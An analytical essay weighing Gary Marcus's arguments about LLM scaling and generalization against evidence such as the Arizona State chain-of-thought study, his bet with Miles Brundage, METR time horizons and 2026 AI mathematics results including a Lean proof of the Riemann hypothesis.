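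OpenAI could do this because reasoning training had become a more efficient use of compute than pre-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The ratio is rough and depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that, under pressure from competitors, OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments.

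GPT-4.5 is much better evidence for Marcus. It was a real increase in scale, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant it to be GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer that OpenAI seems to have judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, OpenAI did withhold the GPT-5 name from a model that fell short, and Marcus conceded more than he needed to.

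Even GPT-4.5 shows only that extra pre-training had become a poor use of resources compared with reasoning training, not that it had stopped helping. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale post-training. Marcus's case against pure scaling also strengthens the case for reasoning training, the method he says does not generalize, because that training let a smaller model overtake a larger one on useful tasks such as coding and search. He can answer that coding has plenty of checkable practice problems. Settling the dispute requires looking at generalization directly.

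### The Arizona State study

Marcus thought *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provided such evidence. He wrote that the study "fully vindicates" him, and that it found the weakness he had described in 1998 "even in the latest, greatest models".

The team built an artificial dataset from four-letter strings, of which there are 26^4, or 456,976, and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE would become EAPPL. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer, as a miniature chain of thought. Because the team trained its models from scratch on only this data, it knew exactly what lay outside their training, which nobody knows for a commercial LLM.

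In the main test, the model had to apply the letter shift twice. An attempt counted only if every step was right.

| Operations in training | Correct on two letter shifts |
|---|---|
| Two letter shifts | 100% |
| The other three combinations | 0.01% |
| One letter shift and one rotation | 0% |
| Two rotations | 0% |

Only the last row involves an operation that was absent from the model's training. The second row is more striking, since the model had been trained on both operations, in either position, and failed only because this combination was new.

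In the second row, the model always got the intermediate string right but then rotated it instead of shifting it again, because in its training data a rotation had always followed an opening letter shift. Marcus's 1998 network generalized in the same way after seeing only strings ending in 0. Even the 0.01% seems to be luck. Zhao and colleagues point to strings such as ANAN, which becomes NANA under either operation. Exactly 26 strings behave this way, or 0.006% of the total, which rounds to the reported score. Two shifts of 13 in a 26-letter alphabet restore the original string, so in effect the model was failing to copy its input, as the 1998 network had.

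Other changes had similar effects. Accuracy fell to zero on letters that had not appeared in training, and on strings of two, three, five or six letters, where the models added or dropped letters to get back to four. They also failed when a problem needed one or three operations instead of two, and inserting meaningless tokens into the question caused many errors.

However, the failures were easy to repair. Further training on as little as 0.015% of the unseen data, about 70 strings if the percentage refers to the full set, was generally enough for the model to learn the new combination quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. That is fair, but so few examples would hardly teach a network the task from scratch, so the model was probably reusing most of what it had learned.

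The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Its main theorem has this form:

test error ≤ training error + Λ × (distance between training and test data) + sampling error

Here Λ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. The inequality gives an upper bound on the error. The bound rises as the test data move away from the training data, but a model's actual error can be far below it. So the theorem supports the idea that models do well near their training data, but it does not prove that they must do badly far from it. Another theorem in the paper predicts failure, but only beyond some threshold, and it does not specify that threshold.

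The study did not test any of the "latest, greatest models". The August 2025 version, which contains the "brittle mirage" wording that Marcus quoted, used a small GPT-2-style network, a 2019 design, with four layers and 32 hidden dimensions. The team got similar results with other sizes, but it had also trained those models itself on letter strings. None of the models had gone through the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues assert that their principles extend to large pre-trained models, but they did not test that. Marcus's description is wrong, and this matters because his claim of full vindication rests on it.

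### Goedecke's objections

The software engineer Sean Goedecke made three objections soon after the study came out, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The best is about the size of the study's model, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). He doubts that the results carry over to models with a billion or a hundred billion parameters. He suggests that reasoning models appeared only in late 2024 because earlier LLMs were not capable enough to build them on.

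Goedecke also argues that shifting letters is computation, not reasoning. A reasoning model considers several approaches, writes something like "wait", and changes direction, whereas the toy problems have a single path. He is right about the problems, but this weakens Marcus's case less than he supposes. Marcus's claim since 1998 has been about applying a rule to new cases, which includes computations such as copying a string.

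Goedecke's remaining complaint is that the study never compares the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their fields. This is a fair criticism of the word "mirage". On this particular task, though, the comparison would probably favour Marcus, since anyone who can shift letters once can do it twice. But people would also bring far more experience to the task than the models, which were trained only on four-letter strings.

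The study does show that a transformer trained to write out its steps can fail in much the same way as Marcus's older networks. His original proof did not cover that design. Whether a model trained on much of the internet fails in the same way is a separate question, and the ARC-AGI results are better evidence on it.

### How the reading spread

Marcus's August 9 post drew over 163,000 views, more than his post on the Apple study. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he collected favourable coverage from CNN, Futurism and The Wall Street Journal and concluded that "LLMs won't lead the way" to AGI. He also cited a survey in which most academic AI researchers doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, which suggests that most academics in the field already shared his view of pure scaling.

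The argument reached its widest audience through a New Yorker article by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who summarises it in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*. He distinguishes pre-training from post-training more carefully than Marcus does. In his metaphor, pre-training builds the car and post-training soups it up. When bigger pre-training runs began to bring smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which he expects to yield better products but no more large leaps.

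The metaphor assumes, without showing, that post-training is a minor adjustment. Post-training isn't inherently minor, and Epoch AI estimates that tripling it was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Newport also quotes Marcus as saying he doesn't hear many companies report that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. It is reasonable to ask whether companies find newer models more useful, but Marcus gives only his impression and doesn't measure the difference.

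*The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), published in The New York Times in September 2025, is more measured than his newsletter. Marcus called GPT-5 "a step forward" that hallucinated less than its predecessors, and said the chances of AGI by 2027 were remote. He proposed three ideas from cognitive science: explicit models of the world, some built-in knowledge of things like space and causality, and separate mechanisms for quick and deliberate thought.

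But Marcus repeats the error about scaling in the essay. He presents GPT-5 as the product of "merely making A.I. bigger" and says many people now think it shows "decisively that scaling has lost steam". He has better examples in the same essay, such as Meta's very large Llama 4, which most people considered a failure. Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2, is a more awkward example. He calls it only moderately better, yet a month earlier he had cited its ARC-AGI-2 score against GPT-5.

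### What Sutton and Karpathy said

That autumn Marcus drew on two eminent researchers for support. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*. His main complaint was that LLMs imitate what people write. He said they have no goals in the world and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. His view of generalization was very close to Marcus's. He called deep learning "really bad" at it, and said that when a network does generalize well, it is because researchers tinkered until it did.

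In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus reacted within minutes of seeing a summary on X of Sutton's interview with Patel, and wrote that one could replace Sutton's name with his own "without changing a word". The transcript does not support this. Sutton told Patel that general methods, such as search and learning, had "just totally won" their old contest with symbolic systems full of human knowledge, whereas Marcus wants to bring symbols back. Marcus did admit in the same post that he and Sutton agree more about the problems than about the solutions.

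Sutton gave Patel no date for AGI, though he expects researchers to reach superintelligence eventually. Earlier in 2025, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reported that he put the chance of human-like AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Undated slides by Sutton give the same figures for human-level AI, and a 10% chance that it never comes. These odds are compatible with the view that LLMs are the wrong route.

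In an October interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, the OpenAI founding member told Patel that this would be the decade of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), not the year of agents. He meant agents one could hire like an employee or an intern. Current ones "just don't work" in that role, he said, although he found the early versions extremely impressive and used them daily. He considered the problems difficult but tractable, and said solving them "just feels like a decade to me". He also said that agents are not very good at going beyond the kinds of material found on the internet, which is Marcus's point about distribution shift. But Karpathy did not want to abandon LLMs. He thought developers need the language model first, and should then find ways to remove some of its memorised knowledge while keeping its problem-solving ability.

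Marcus (2025), in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, listed both men with the Apple study, the Arizona State study and GPT-5, and summarised Karpathy as saying that agents "aren't anywhere close" and AGI is a decade away. Marcus got the timeline right, but it is not a sceptical one. Karpathy wrote afterwards, as Roytburg (2025) reported, that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". Marcus himself had written in August that AGI would come, "maybe in the next decade". The newsletter Newcomer pointed out at the time that Karpathy's message differed from that of sceptics like Marcus. Karpathy's low opinion of agents did not last either. Two months after the interview, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

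## Marcus's public bets and how they stand

Marcus has often challenged AI optimists to bet on their forecasts, including Elon Musk on two occasions. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), Vivek Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against Musk's view that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Musk had not replied when the article was published. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, with an investor putting up most of the money, but Musk does not appear to have accepted. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, rates Musk's prediction "mostly false".

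### The bet with Miles Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, the G in AGI.

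If *p* is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even on average when

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only decides where the loser's money goes. This doesn't change the break-even point. The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%. He and Brundage later added a note advising readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

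A panel of judges chosen by agreement will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it. The winning systems may be partly tailored to each task, but they should not be ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

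Three of the ten tasks are at the level of a major prize: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage needs at least one of these to win, even if AI can do the other seven. That may be why 54 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him only a 17% chance in January 2025, on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Their forecast is almost two years old and doesn't account for any of the mathematical results of 2026.

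### Eight of the ten tasks

In December 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, and the evidence since that post is uneven.

The evidence is thinnest for films and novels. A system must follow the plot of a new work, explain what drives the characters and, for a film, know when to laugh, all without reading reviews or making anything up. The work has to be new because a model's training data may include thousands of pages about an older one. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, but there seems to be no published test on the bet's terms.

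Biographies and obituaries must match those in The New York Times in length and quality, without obvious hallucinations, and legal briefs must be persuasive and cite no invented cases. Marcus wrote in the same December post that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations. That may not matter much for the briefs, because the bet allows some tailoring and a program can look up every case before anyone files the brief. It is unclear how many briefs in a row the judges will want to see, since the terms give no number.

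The video game task requires a system to learn almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 comes close, but the games in that benchmark are small, and "almost any" presumably includes long commercial games.

The coding task requires a system to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from talking to a non-expert. The best general evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable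 answers, and reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would have had a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Marcus called GPT-5 underwhelming, but it came early in a steep rise.

These figures are imprecise. METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *AI 157 burn the boats*, was 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly all of the old tasks. The larger problem for Brundage is that a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while the bet requires reliable success. Code can also pass every test and still have bugs.

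For books and screenplays, AI must work with little or no human involvement, and the judges will have to rely on taste. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on one forecaster's predictions, considered the easier goal of turning a one-paragraph prompt into an original ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. The two AI models that the forecaster consulted agreed that this was clearly not possible yet, which is weak evidence in Marcus's favour.

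### Discoveries and proofs

The other two tasks are making a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery and translating written proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage's position improved most on these tasks in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release that covered 372 open problems.

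Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average one took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of everything it tried. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

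One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that it is hard to do even slightly better than standard methods on many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He adds that people still understood almost none of the 372 results.

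Leech and colleagues rate at least three of these results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A result that needed only one prompt also meets the bet's condition of little or no human involvement. But the judges would have to agree that mathematics counts as science and that a proof few people understand can shift a paradigm. Brundage cannot win without at least one of the three prize-level tasks, so those two rulings could decide the bet.

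The proof-translation task has the clearest test. Marcus and Brundage specify 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all building on material already in formal libraries, and the system must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). It would need to succeed on nearly 97% to have an even chance.

The standard tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, many of which were harder than those in a typical paper. The difficulty may be keeping the Lean proof faithful to the original. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who examined OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found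 that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof can be correct even if it differs from the written proof, but the bet requires a translation, so a different proof of the same theorem might not count. Nobody appears to have run the 20-paper test.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals zero. The zeros that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced lie in a vertical strip, and under the hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line.

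Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled it, and several independent programs checked the logic. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reached the same conclusion in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

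Marcus responded on November 22 in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*. He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Other fields have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an "absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalize to much else.

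Marcus is right about Alpöge's role, but the October results make it hard to argue that AI needs an expert guide to solve open problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. An expert may still make the difference on the hardest problems. The October result closest to the Riemann hypothesis ruled out zeros in the outer parts of the critical strip, and OpenAI has said it did not come from the standard procedure.

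Marcus overstates Lean's role when he calls it an "AI solving system". Lean checks proofs, but a person or model has to find them. It can still help a model search by showing immediately which steps fail, so the model can try again, much as running code helped with the Apple puzzles. Marcus is right that medicine and business lack an equivalent.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue was built to play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write and program. The proof also doesn't look much like brute force. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, traces one hard estimate through several advanced areas of number theory. The estimate is that, over suitable ranges, certain weighted counts of primes exceed their expected values by little more than the square root of the numbers involved. A zero of the zeta function to the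 right of the centre line would contradict this, and the function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

Marcus also wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that he had heard of no new techniques in it. The page count came from Alpöge, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted the next day that it was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that passed all of Rubinstein's checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of the original length, so much of the length that Marcus held against the original proof was unnecessary. It is still hard to judge whether the proof contains new ideas. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and does not prove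 thirteen statements on which the central inequality depends.

The shorter version is also relevant to the bet's coding task, because it is far longer than 10,000 lines and a machine has checked all of it. But experts produced it from an exact mathematical statement, which a non-expert describing an app cannot supply.

### Are the gains limited to answers a computer can check?

Marcus says the Riemann proof bears out his 2024 prediction that AI would improve most in fields where a computer can verify the answer. METR's November update supports him. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. METR staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found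 that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gains are larger where answers are checkable but not limited to those fields.

Physics shows a similar divide. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's Codex tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The team at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

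These problems were new, but the methods for solving them were mostly familiar. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Astra solved 46 even without web access, so it had probably memorised much of the literature. One problem asked for a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made the sort of mistake Marcus's theory predicts by using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly.

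Chandra and colleagues also say that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. They have not measured this and acknowledge that other physicists' experience may differ.

All this fits Marcus's 2024 prediction better than it fits his older argument about distribution shift. Developers have no easy way to score a model's choice of research question, so models may lack judgment because they have had little useful practice, even if they generalize well. If lack of practice is the obstacle, better ways of scoring judgment should narrow the gap. If the argument about distribution shift is right, models would improve on the kinds of judgment they had practised but still fail on unfamiliar ones. The METR results do not show which explanation is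 right.

### His yearly predictions

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*, and by his own count 16 of the 17 in which he had high confidence came true. There was no AGI, and hallucinations and reasoning errors persisted. He also said that agents would be unreliable except perhaps in narrow uses, and Newport largely agrees in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Newport found that the success of coding agents had not been matched in other kinds of work, and describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes on a drop-down menu. Marcus's score is good, but nine of the 17 were predictions that something would continue, which are usually safe. With medium confidence, he had also suggested that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025. That seems to have been wrong, since in December he was still predicting the fall and said valuations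 might rise first.

For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. The prediction about AGI has held so far, at least by his own definition. His doubt about public disagreement has not held up as well, because the *State of AI Report* forecast in October that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to score that forecast properly because the report doesn't define AGI. Lee contrasts it with the LEAP expert panel, which defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050, but its members answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results.

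Marcus also expected more work on neurosymbolic AI, and the use of Lean alongside language models supports that prediction. His 2026 list included no prediction about mathematics. His claim that 2025 would be known as the peak of an AI bubble is harder to judge. In *Game over, man* (2026), posted on November 16, he wrote that the bubble seemed to have finally popped, and noted that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since he called the peak in September 2025. Three days after the post, Anthropic went public in what Newsroom America called a blockbuster offering.
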